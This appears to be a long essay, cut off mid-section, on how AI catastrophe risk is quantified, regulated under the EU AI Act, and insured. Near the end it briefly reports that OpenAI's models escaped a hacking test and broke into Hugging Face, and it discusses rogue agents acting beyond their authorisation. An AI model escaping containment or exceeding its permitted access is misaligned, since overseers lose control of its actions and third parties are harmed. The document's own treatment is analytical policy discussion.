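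Bayesians reply that a probability can be a rational degree of belief. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1920s and 1930s by connecting belief with betting. If you think an event has a 10 per cent chance, you should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. The event can be a one-off, but your prices for different bets must be consistent with one another.

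The 2023 survey's medians were 10 per cent for extinction through loss of control and 5 per cent for extinction through AI advances of any kind. Someone who accepts both would pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if loss of control causes extinction, and sell for $5 a ticket worth $100 if AI causes it in any way. If the first ticket pays out, so does the second, and he has to hand over his winnings, so he loses at least $5 whatever happens. The bets are hypothetical, since nobody could collect on extinction. Bayesians conclude that he is irrational, and that he should revise his prices according to the rules of probability when he gets new evidence.

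De Finetti summed up his position as "probability does not exist", meaning that it exists only in people's minds. Ewald's remark that there is no risk in reality sounds very similar, but Ewald still wanted a table of accidents, whereas de Finetti thought people could have a probability without one.

The Bayesian reply is sound, but it shows only that a person may legitimately assign a probability to AI catastrophe. Two people can each be perfectly consistent while one says 0.01 per cent and the other 99.9 per cent. To decide whom to trust, one would normally check their calibration, that is, whether events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. For a weather forecaster, a few hundred days of forecasts and outcomes are enough for this check.

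Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance this decade and another gives it 1 per cent. If the decade passes safely, the first had given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent. A reader who trusted them equally at the start should now give the first forecaster a weight of

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

So the reader learns almost nothing from waiting ten years. Forecasts like Christiano's are easier to test, because someone who predicts a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe every year gives only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If no catastrophe occurred in that time, the same reader would reduce the weight on this forecast to about 0.28, compared with a forecast of 1 per cent every year. Even this test is biased, because people can carry it out only if enough of them survive.

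### Can other forecasts stand in for the missing record?

Knight allowed that one can judge an estimate of a unique event by the past record of the person who makes it. AI forecasters now have such a record. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

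In the December 2024 round of the researchers' survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The 5 per cent figure for extinction that appears in so many articles came from the same kind of respondents.

Todd scored forecasts of AI capability and revenue but none of catastrophe, so the record doesn't show that forecasters who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the danger. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so a forecaster can underestimate what AI can do and still be right about its effects. The record does count against anyone who felt safe because they thought powerful AI was decades away.

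The tournament's organizers looked at this more directly in 2025, when some of its short-term questions had resolved. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with how much long-run danger they saw, so Knight's exception helps very little here.

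AI may eventually make better forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is unknown how far this success extends to less ordinary questions, such as what effects a given policy would have.

### The numbers under Dean's wider definition

Mitchell Dean's account of risk requires only that people put an event into a form they can calculate with and act on, which they can do without an insurer's table. Some of the estimates meet this requirement. Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074 per cent, and experts put it at 0.55 per cent. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of seven or eight, but both groups consider extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Someone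 dividing a research budget between the two dangers can use this ratio without deciding which group's estimates are right.

Conditional estimates are more useful still. An official can see from the fall in the biosecurity specialists' estimate, from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent, roughly how much they think certain safeguards would achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano as putting the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 per cent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he also gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, and a listener who accepts his figures has a reason to want that pause.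 A bare p(doom) of 10 per cent gives no such guidance, because it already includes a guess about what everyone will do.

Dean's definition may be too broad, however, since an astrologer also makes events comparable and open to action. Bernoulli's smallpox figures had the further merit that later records could correct them, which is also partly true of estimates for cyberattacks and epidemics. People can only argue about estimates of extinction. These qualify as risks under Dean's definition because people can reason with them, but an official who relied on them would seldom find out if he was wrong.

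### Where the numbers appear, and who acts on them

The most famous public warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, gives no probability. Its single sentence, which many leading researchers signed in 2023, says that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaving out a number allowed people who would have disagreed about it to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, does cite figures to support its case, including the 38 per cent of surveyed researchers who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe.

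The machine learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his career (openparliament.ca). Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports this warning alongside Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, which it presents as his personal figure.

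No developer is known to have held back a model because someone's p(doom) exceeded a limit. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 depended on capability tests, and its rules did not require staff to estimate the probability of extinction. California's SB 53 does not specify a probability, and the European code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers estimate systemic risk in numbers or in words.

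A probability estimate of catastrophe also does not determine what should be done about it. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought slower AI progress would be better for humanity and 38 per cent wanted it faster. In a different survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys had different respondents and questions, so the difference in results is not clear evidence that it did.

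Foucault's idea of government also covers the ways people direct themselves, and the estimates probably have more effect here. A researcher who believes in a 10 per cent chance of extinction has a strong reason to work on safety, and a politician who hears the figure from AI companies' own staff may decide to hold a hearing. However, the effect of the estimates is hard to separate from the effect of the arguments and the people who make them.

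### Numerical risk thresholds

Other industries do make approval depend on a probability. American aviation rules require the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner to be no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most an industry may normally impose on a member of the public, and about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

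The tournament's forecasts fall on both sides of the British limit. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the AI experts' 3 per cent comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is well over the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about 1 in 20,000, which is under it, although regulators are usually stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Whoever chose the forecasters would in effect decide whether AI was tolerable, and a company that could choose its own would be tempted to pick those who gave low estimates.

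A developer could not prove from experience that it complies with a risk limit. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 years of operation without an accident. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by testing parts and combining their failure rates, but nobody has failure rates for the stages of an AI takeover.

In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three students proposed that AI companies calculate the chance of losing control of a very powerful system. They named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who by one account was willing to allow the first atomic test only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about 3 in a million. Compton's colleagues had never seen a nuclear explosion, but they understood the reactions well enough to calculate whether burning air would lose heat faster than it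 produced it. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so a similar calculation would rest mostly on its assumptions.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest a compromise in which a company would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that level to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and base its decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities. They think risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. The acceptable level would still force the company to explain why it had set a capability threshold where it did.

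Elon Musk's company xAI has tied the release of its models to a different kind of number, a test score. Under its August 2025 framework, a model could be released only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest. Outsiders can check the result by running the test themselves, but nobody knows how much a lower rate of lying reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

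## Do the risk tiers of the EU AI Act govern by calculation?

The European Union's AI Act defines risk in terms of probability, but the lawmakers who wrote it decided how strictly to regulate AI by listing uses, without first estimating how likely each use was to cause harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, tie their approval of an airliner to a probability of failure. Most of the calculation that the AI Act does require comes after uses have been sorted into these lists, and the company that sells the AI system has to do it.

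### What the Act bans, regulates and leaves alone

Article 5 bans certain practices outright. For instance, companies may not sell AI that manipulates people into decisions that seriously harm them, and employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The article also bans using AI to predict crimes from a profile alone.

The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet rules on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. General-purpose models,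 including those with systemic risk, have separate rules.

| Category | What puts an AI system there | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practice | Article 5 lists the practice | No sale or use |
| High-risk product | It is a product that needs a third-party check under EU law, or a safety component of one | Duties on risk management, data, documentation and oversight |
| High-risk use | Annex III lists the use and no exemption applies | The same duties |
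| Transparency duty | It talks to people or produces synthetic images, sound or text, for example | Somebody must disclose this |
| Everything else | None of the above applies | No such requirements |

The Commission usually draws this scheme as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gil Gasiola points out that the transparency duties ("limited risk") apply alongside the other rules, so they are not really a separate level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must disclose that it is a machine and also meet the high-risk requirements. He adds a missing level for AI systems in a listed area that do not pose a significant risk and so are exempt from most of the high-risk rules.

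The European Commission (2025) says that, while preparing its 2021 proposal, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. This figure describes how much of the market the Commission meant to leave alone, not how much harm those systems do.

### Lists in place of sums

Under Article 3 of the Act, the size of a risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Taken literally, this definition would let an official compare the risks of different uses of AI. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected 1 in 100 qualified applicants and an exam-marking tool wrongly failed 1 in 500 students, she would also need a scale showing how much worse it is to miss out on a job than to fail an exam, but the Act contains neither such rates nor such a scale.

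The Act justifies its risk tiers in words rather than by calculation. According to Recital 57, in the Act's preamble, hiring tools belong among the high-risk systems because they may have an "appreciable impact on future career prospects", livelihoods and workers' rights. This is a sensible reason for regulating them, but it concerns how serious the harm could be and leaves out how often it happens.

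In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation that used closed questions and suggested answers. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, conclude that the regulators were "generally disinterested in statistical evidence" about which systems might be harmful. Parliament and the national governments then negotiated over the list of high-risk systems in Annex III. In 2023, for example, Parliament wanted to add the programs that choose what people see on the largest social media platforms, but the final Act leaves them out.

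Parliament's text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also defined "significant risk" by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the effects, and by whether they fall on one person, many people or a particular group. The final Act still uses the phrase to decide which systems are exempt, but does not define it.

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the annex's eight areas and its risk is "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the systems already listed. The Commission must consider factors such as how many people the system could affect, whether it has already caused harm, whether its results can be reversed, and its likely benefits. The article has no formula for combining these factors. It also compares new uses with the systems already listed, although nobody measured the risk of those systems.

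### A hiring tool under Articles 6 and 9

Imagine a company that sells software for scoring job applicants' written answers. The software ranks the applicants, and an employer invites the top 20 to an interview. Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, so the tool is presumably high-risk. The company can still look for a way out in Article 6, which exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

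- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

The provider makes this assessment itself. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the assessment starts from the intended purpose the provider specifies. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment, enter the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on this by 2 February 2026, but in May it released only a draft for comment, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification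 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

In its page of examples on *Employment*, the European Commission classes a tool for scoring applicants' answers as high-risk because it will materially influence who gets an interview. It also classes a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk if the ranking is a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even if they are free to overrule it. This is stricter than the New York law on hiring software, under which an employer may decide that a score is only one factor among several. The Commission would exempt programs that check whether a lawyer is on the official register or schedule interviews. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs is outside the category altogether.

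These distinctions depend on the job the software does. A scheduling program with a fault that loses most applicants' requests for a sign-language interpreter could do more harm than a careful scoring tool. It would still look like a narrow procedural task when its provider classified it, because the exemption depends on the provider's description, not on a measured rate of harm.

If the company accepts that its tool is high-risk, Article 9 requires it to run a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them (including those from foreseeable misuse) and reduce them, first through design and then through safeguards and information for users. It must revise its estimates as data come in from customers. It must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

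Calculation does enter the Act here. The company might take 10,000 old applications, have experts decide which applicants were qualified, and find that the tool rejects 8 per cent of the qualified men and 12 per cent of the qualified women. If the company has set a maximum gap of 2 percentage points, the tool fails. Engineers then retrain it, the rates become 9 and 10 per cent, and it passes. A competitor with the same initial results could have passed the first time by setting its limit at 5 points, because Article 9 does not specify the limit.

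Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. If only 50 of the qualified applicants use wheelchairs and the tool rejects 5 of them, its measured error rate for this group is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 22 per cent. A test that works well for men and women may provide very little information about how the tool treats the people whom anti-discrimination law most needs to protect.

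After the retraining, the tool still rejects 1 in 10 qualified women. The Act allows this if the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, explains that the provider makes this judgment and may not sell the system if it finds the risk unacceptable. European standards bodies are writing a standard on how to make the judgment, described in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the Act. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests borrowing the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. This would give companies a way to reason about the problem, but British regulators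 combine the rule with an upper limit on the yearly chance of death, and the Act has no comparable limit for unfair rejection.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. If 50 employers in a city buy the same hiring tool, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all 50. The provider could argue that Article 9 does not cover this problem, because its customers cause it and no change to the software would solve it.

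### Ebers on a truly risk-based Act

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law in Estonia, supports regulating AI according to risk but thinks the Act often fails to do so. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that such regulation should rest on evidence, weigh benefits against harms, impose burdens in proportion to the risk, and change when the original assessment proves wrong. Lawmakers produced the Act's categories through political compromise, and he calls the result largely arbitrary.

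He gives one example where the Act seems too strict and one where it seems too lax. A program that only finds duplicates in a dataset may fall under Annex III because of the field it is used in, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are outside the Act. The EU treaties leave defence largely to national governments, so this second example is weaker evidence of bad risk assessment than it looks.

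Ebers's point about benefits is stronger. Suppose an opaque neural network finds 95 of every 100 tumours in a set of scans, while a program that doctors can fully understand finds 88. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that finding seven more tumours outweighs the opacity. The AI Act applies to the same device, but it is unclear whether it allows this argument. Article 7 mentions benefits only for changes to Annex III, and he wants the Commission to weigh them as a separate criterion.

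Ebers believes that the Commission can fix much of this without a new law, through guidelines, technical standards and its power to amend Annex III. The technology industry has an interest in this conclusion, and Ebers discloses that CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported the paper. He says the views are his own, and his claim about missing evidence matches what the Commission itself admitted.

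He discusses less that the proposed repair would let the Commission add uses only within the eight existing areas. However strong the evidence became, the Commission could not add social media recommendations to the list unless they fell within one of those areas. Otherwise, Parliament and the national governments would have to add a ninth area. Evidence could make the list more accurate within the existing areas, but lawmakers chose those areas without it.

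### Rights that one cannot add up

Other critics object to measuring harms to rights at all. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, compare the Act with the EU's 2016 data protection law, which they regard as rights-based. In their view, the move to a risk-based approach undermines the protection of human rights. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whom Ebers quotes, accept that some violations are larger or more blameworthy than others, but deny that one can simply rank them from trivial to serious.

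Suppose a hiring tool rejects 3 in every 10,000 applicants because it classifies them as pregnant. An insurer would call this a low rate, and a provider might call it an acceptable residual risk if the tool were otherwise fair. But each rejection is unlawful discrimination, and the strength of each woman's claim does not depend on how many others were rejected for the same reason. D'Alembert made a similar objection to Bernoulli, that an average gain for a population did not settle what one person should accept.

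*Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) replies that European law treats rights as less absolute than its rhetoric suggests, and that the rights in data protection law and the AI Act work in practice as ways to manage risks and balance interests. European courts do balance most rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit them if the limits are necessary and proportionate. For example, a court might let an employer check whether an applicant has a criminal record, even though the check invades the applicant's privacy.

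Rights can be traded off against other interests, apart from a few absolute ones such as the right not to be tortured. But a judge balances rights in public, after hearing the person harmed, and has to give reasons that a higher court can review. Under Article 9, a company does the balancing internally, before it knows who the applicants will be. The Act leaves other law in place, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination. But first she has to suspect that the software treated her unfairly, and she may have no reason to if she receives only a polite refusal.

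### Older product-safety law in the language of risk

In *Risky Applications*, Alexis Galan and Rebecca Schmidt study the 2021 proposal for the Act using genealogy, a method Foucault made famous, which traces how an idea acquired its present meaning and uses. They treat risk as a form of knowledge and a technique for monitoring things, and deny that the word has one obvious meaning. They find a good deal of continuity between the proposal and EU product safety law. They also stress that private bodies help define the risks, because the companies and engineers who write technical standards understand the technology better than most officials.

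The AI Act defines risk in almost the same terms as the EU's general product safety law of 2023. It also took its conformity assessments, technical standards and CE mark from the rules for products such as toys and machines. Its method of listing has a precedent in European machinery law, which has for decades listed machines, including circular saws and metal presses, that need stricter checks than others.

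But product-safety officials sometimes do calculate. EU guidelines from 2010 show how to assess a hammer with a weak head. The head has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking during the hammer's life. If it breaks, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a piece hits the user's upper body, then a 1 in 3 chance that it hits the head, and a 1 in 20 chance that it hits an eye:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

The inspector then looks up this probability and the severity of the injury in a table. Loss of sight in one eye at that probability counts as a high risk. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) now includes criteria for assessing the level of risk of consumer products.

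These figures come largely from a laboratory test and the proportions of the human body, so they are rougher than an insurer's table. Another inspector can still dispute the 1 in 20 and see whether the result changes, but nobody can test the listing of hiring tools in Annex III this way. For the tiers, lawmakers adopted product safety's definition of risk and its paperwork, but not this arithmetic.

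The tiers are not risks by Ewald's standard. They are not based on rates, and they assign no sum of money to the harm, since any fines go to public funds and not to rejected applicants. Article 9 comes closer to the standard, because a provider that measures how often its tool wrongly rejects qualified people has a rate and a population, the first two of Ewald's marks. But error rates for one company's product don't show whether hiring is a more dangerous use of AI than, say, advertising.

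Sociologists who follow the German theorist Niklas Luhmann would instead distinguish risk from danger. People face a risk when they may suffer from their own decisions and a danger when they may suffer from someone else's. An employer that buys a hiring tool takes a risk, and the applicants face a danger. In their view, experts and politicians used to have separate jobs in risk regulation, at least officially. Experts estimated the chance of a nuclear accident, for example, and politicians decided whether the country should accept it. The AI Act combines these jobs, because lawmakers had to decide which values matter most before they could say which uses put values at risk. Vargas and De Gregorio describe a broader change of this kind in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026), arguing that the EU's approach to digital risk has moved from scientific evidence towards constitutional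 values.

A scholar of governmentality would pay less attention to whether the risks are real quantities than to how the categories turn a vague field into one that officials can count and inspect. Before the Act, Europe had thousands of companies selling many kinds of software. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have "providers" and "deployers" with separate duties, each high-risk system will have a technical file, and officials will be able to look up most of these systems in a database. A 2026 amendment also adds codes that show which types of AI an outside assessor is competent to check, such as AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0401 for emerging technologies, including AI agents.

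That reading fits the text well, but it would also fit many laws that have nothing to do with probability. A French decree of 1810 sorted foul-smelling workshops into three classes, with stricter rules on where the worst could operate, and made them visible to officials in much the same way. The reading also describes only a plan, since the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The AI Act could, however, produce data for later calculation. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, and regulators might eventually be able to compare rates of harm across the uses in Annex III. Similarly, French mining statistics were collected before anyone could use them to insure miners.

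### The Digital Omnibus of July 2026

The EU changed the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The stated reasons are administrative. Technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and companies would have faced higher costs than lawmakers had expected. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it promised an "innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act. The preamble contains no suggestion that hiring tools had proved safer than people thought in 2024.

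It also does not estimate the harm that the delay might allow. Suppose that AI tools treat 10,000 applicants in the EU unfairly every month and that the Act's duties would have halved this number. A delay of 16 months would then mean 80,000 additional cases of unfair treatment. These figures are invented, but a government that really managed risk by calculation would want to know the true ones. The real loss could be much smaller, because duties without standards or inspectors might have produced a lot of paperwork and little protection.

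The rules for older systems are further evidence that the timetable does not follow risk. A private company's hiring tool that first goes on sale on 1 December 2027 can stay on the market without meeting the high-risk duties until somebody significantly changes its design. An identical tool that first goes on sale two days later must meet them from the start, although it poses the same danger to job applicants. Legislators often protect existing products in this way so that companies can plan.

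The amendment also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies claim the Article 6 exemption honestly. A provider claiming the exemption must still register its system in the database, but no longer has to include a short summary of its grounds. The provider keeps the full assessment and has to share it only if an authority asks.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but extended the bans. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, often through "nudification" apps. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include this ban. Soon afterwards, users of the social network X began getting xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about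 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Parliament and the national governments added the ban during the negotiations.

Evidence of frequent and serious harm makes this ban easier to defend as a response to risk than most of those on the original list. But lawmakers did not compare the harm with that of other uses, or work out a level above which a use becomes unacceptable. The preamble describes such images as sexual violence and refers to an "urgent need" for a prohibition. Most people would probably agree with that judgment whether the figure were 3 million or 30,000.

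The ban does leave some room for probability. It covers apps whose purpose is to make such images, and also general image generators if these images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A regulator could test this by making 1,000 attempts to get round a filter and counting the failures, but the law sets no maximum failure rate. Deciding how many failures are too many resembles the decision about the Birmingham water company and the frost, since it concerns what a reasonable provider would have foreseen and done.

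Politics and administrative delay therefore explain the two main changes better than any new assessment of risk. Lawmakers left the list of uses in Annex III unchanged, so nothing learned since 2024 has affected which uses it covers. The delay will also make it harder to base later revisions on evidence. Until December 2027, few companies will have to monitor hiring tools under the Act or report the serious incidents they cause. The Commission would need those records to judge whether the list covers the right uses.

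## Can an AI catastrophe be insured?

Insurers need the records of harm that the European Commission lacks, and enough money to pay claims. Whether they can cover a loss from AI depends largely on how big the loss is. They already pay some claims when a company's AI makes an ordinary mistake. A flaw that hit thousands of businesses at once might cost billions, but people who weren't affected could still share the cost. If AI destroyed most of the world's wealth or killed everyone, no scheme could compensate the victims.

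### The conditions of insurability

An insurer can usually offer cover if a type of loss meets six conditions:

- Many people or firms face similar losses.
- One customer's loss does not make another's much more likely.
- The insurer can estimate how often losses happen and how large they are.
- The largest possible loss is one the insurer could pay.
- Customers do not become much more careless once they have cover, a problem known as moral hazard.
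- Customers can afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs.

Insurers often cover losses that don't meet all of these conditions. They insure satellites, although there are few of them, and the fire insurers O'Malley describes worked without actuarial tables. But the more conditions a loss fails to meet, the harder it is to find a price that both insurer and customer will accept.

The industry has a longer checklist of nine criteria, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Geneva Association, the insurers' own research body, applied it to generative AI in October 2025. It found that generative AI violated three criteria, strained five and met one. In Allen's fuller discussion the three failures are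 the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know far more about their use of AI than insurers do. (His summary lists the frequency of losses in place of the average loss.)

Allen illustrates the problem of the average loss with sums that range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost over a chatbot's false statement to a customer, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement over how it obtained its training data. These are very different events, and no insurer would put a dented car and a sunken tanker in one class just because both involve vehicles. The range suggests that "AI losses" are not a single class of like instances, in Knight's sense. It is weaker evidence that nobody can price any of them.

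The lack of information is a more serious problem. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market about AI, and reported that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

### When every customer uses the same model

Suppose 10,000 firms use AI to deal with customers, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of an error that costs it $1 million. The pure premium is $10,000 per firm. The standard deviation of one firm's yearly loss, *s*, is about $99,500.

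The variance of a loss is the square of its standard deviation. For the total loss of *n* firms, one adds the variance of each firm and a further amount for each pair whose losses tend to come together. If the correlation between any two firms is *r*, this gives *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

As the insurer adds customers, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* does not change, so the variance never falls below *s*²*r*.

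If losses are uncorrelated across 10,000 firms, the standard deviation of the average loss is about $1,000, which a modest safety margin would cover. A correlation of 0.05 raises it to about $22,300, more than twice the premium.

A correlation of 0.05 would arise if all the firms used the same model and there were a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a flaw that made them all fail together. About 95 per cent of expected claims would still come from separate errors, so the insurer's records would probably look reassuring for decades. In the year of the flaw, claims would come to $10 billion, compared with the $100 million the insurer collects each year in pure premiums.

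The insurer can reduce the danger by choosing customers that use different models. If the firms were divided equally among four models, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of such a flaw, the standard deviation would fall by half, to about $11,200. Dividing them this way helps less if developers train their models on similar data and so give them similar flaws. The insurer can also limit what it pays for any one event, but then its customers bear the part of the loss they most need to insure.

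Allen's first recommendation is a shared database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. It would help insurers price separate errors, and might reveal small failures that several firms shared. But if no flaw had ever hit everyone, insurers could learn very little from the database about how often one would.

### A loss of $10 trillion

Consider a catastrophe with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and a cost of $10 trillion. The expected cost per year is

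0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Large AI companies could perhaps pay a premium of that size between them. But an insurer that saved every premium would need 1,000 years to accumulate $10 trillion, and the catastrophe might happen in the first year, so the insurer has to be able to pay from the start.

Much of the insurance industry's capacity for very large losses comes from reinsurers. The broker Aon estimated their worldwide capital at about $735 billion in mid-2025, enough to pay about 7 per cent of this loss. Even if that capital has grown a good deal since, it would still fall far short, and it must also pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they reinsure.

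Investors would want a return for putting $10 trillion at risk. If they asked for 5 per cent a year on top of what safe investments pay, the insurer would need $500 billion a year, fifty times the expected loss. The policy would be unaffordable even if everybody agreed on the 0.1 per cent probability. Better forecasts therefore wouldn't make a catastrophe of this scale insurable.

### Exclusions and silence

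Many insurers are excluding AI even from policies that would cost them far less than a catastrophe. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. Its exclusion for general liability took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Allen, more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests.

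The insurer W. R. Berkley has the most broadly worded exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer sued a clinic over a wrong bill and alleged that AI software had produced it, the clinic could lose its cover because of the allegation, even if a clerk had made the mistake. AIG has also filed for the right to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to apply it.

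Allen also reproduces a Geneva Association chart showing how eight kinds of business policy treat 14 types of AI loss. Of the 112 combinations, insurers fully cover 13, partly cover 9 and exclude 90. This makes the gap in coverage look larger than it is, because a firm that can insure against claims of biased hiring under its employment policy does not need its cyber policy to cover them too.

Most insurers have not said whether they cover AI losses. Martin Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND, who read insurers' filings with state regulators. They found the insurers that exclude AI losses directly in the filings but identified the silent ones by elimination, so the number of silent insurers is less certain. When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and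 customer may learn only in court whether it covers an AI loss.

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried. They point out that existing liability policies already cover some AI claims without naming AI, and predict that dedicated AI policies will grow like cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But he also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty security update disabled millions of computers at unrelated organizations. Cyber insurers have therefore survived correlated losses before, although nobody knows how much worse a flaw in a widely used AI model would be.

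AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, add another difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face. A later review, written with about 700 security executives, advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. The Insurance Services Office had already said it was drafting exclusions for agents.

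### Policies written for AI

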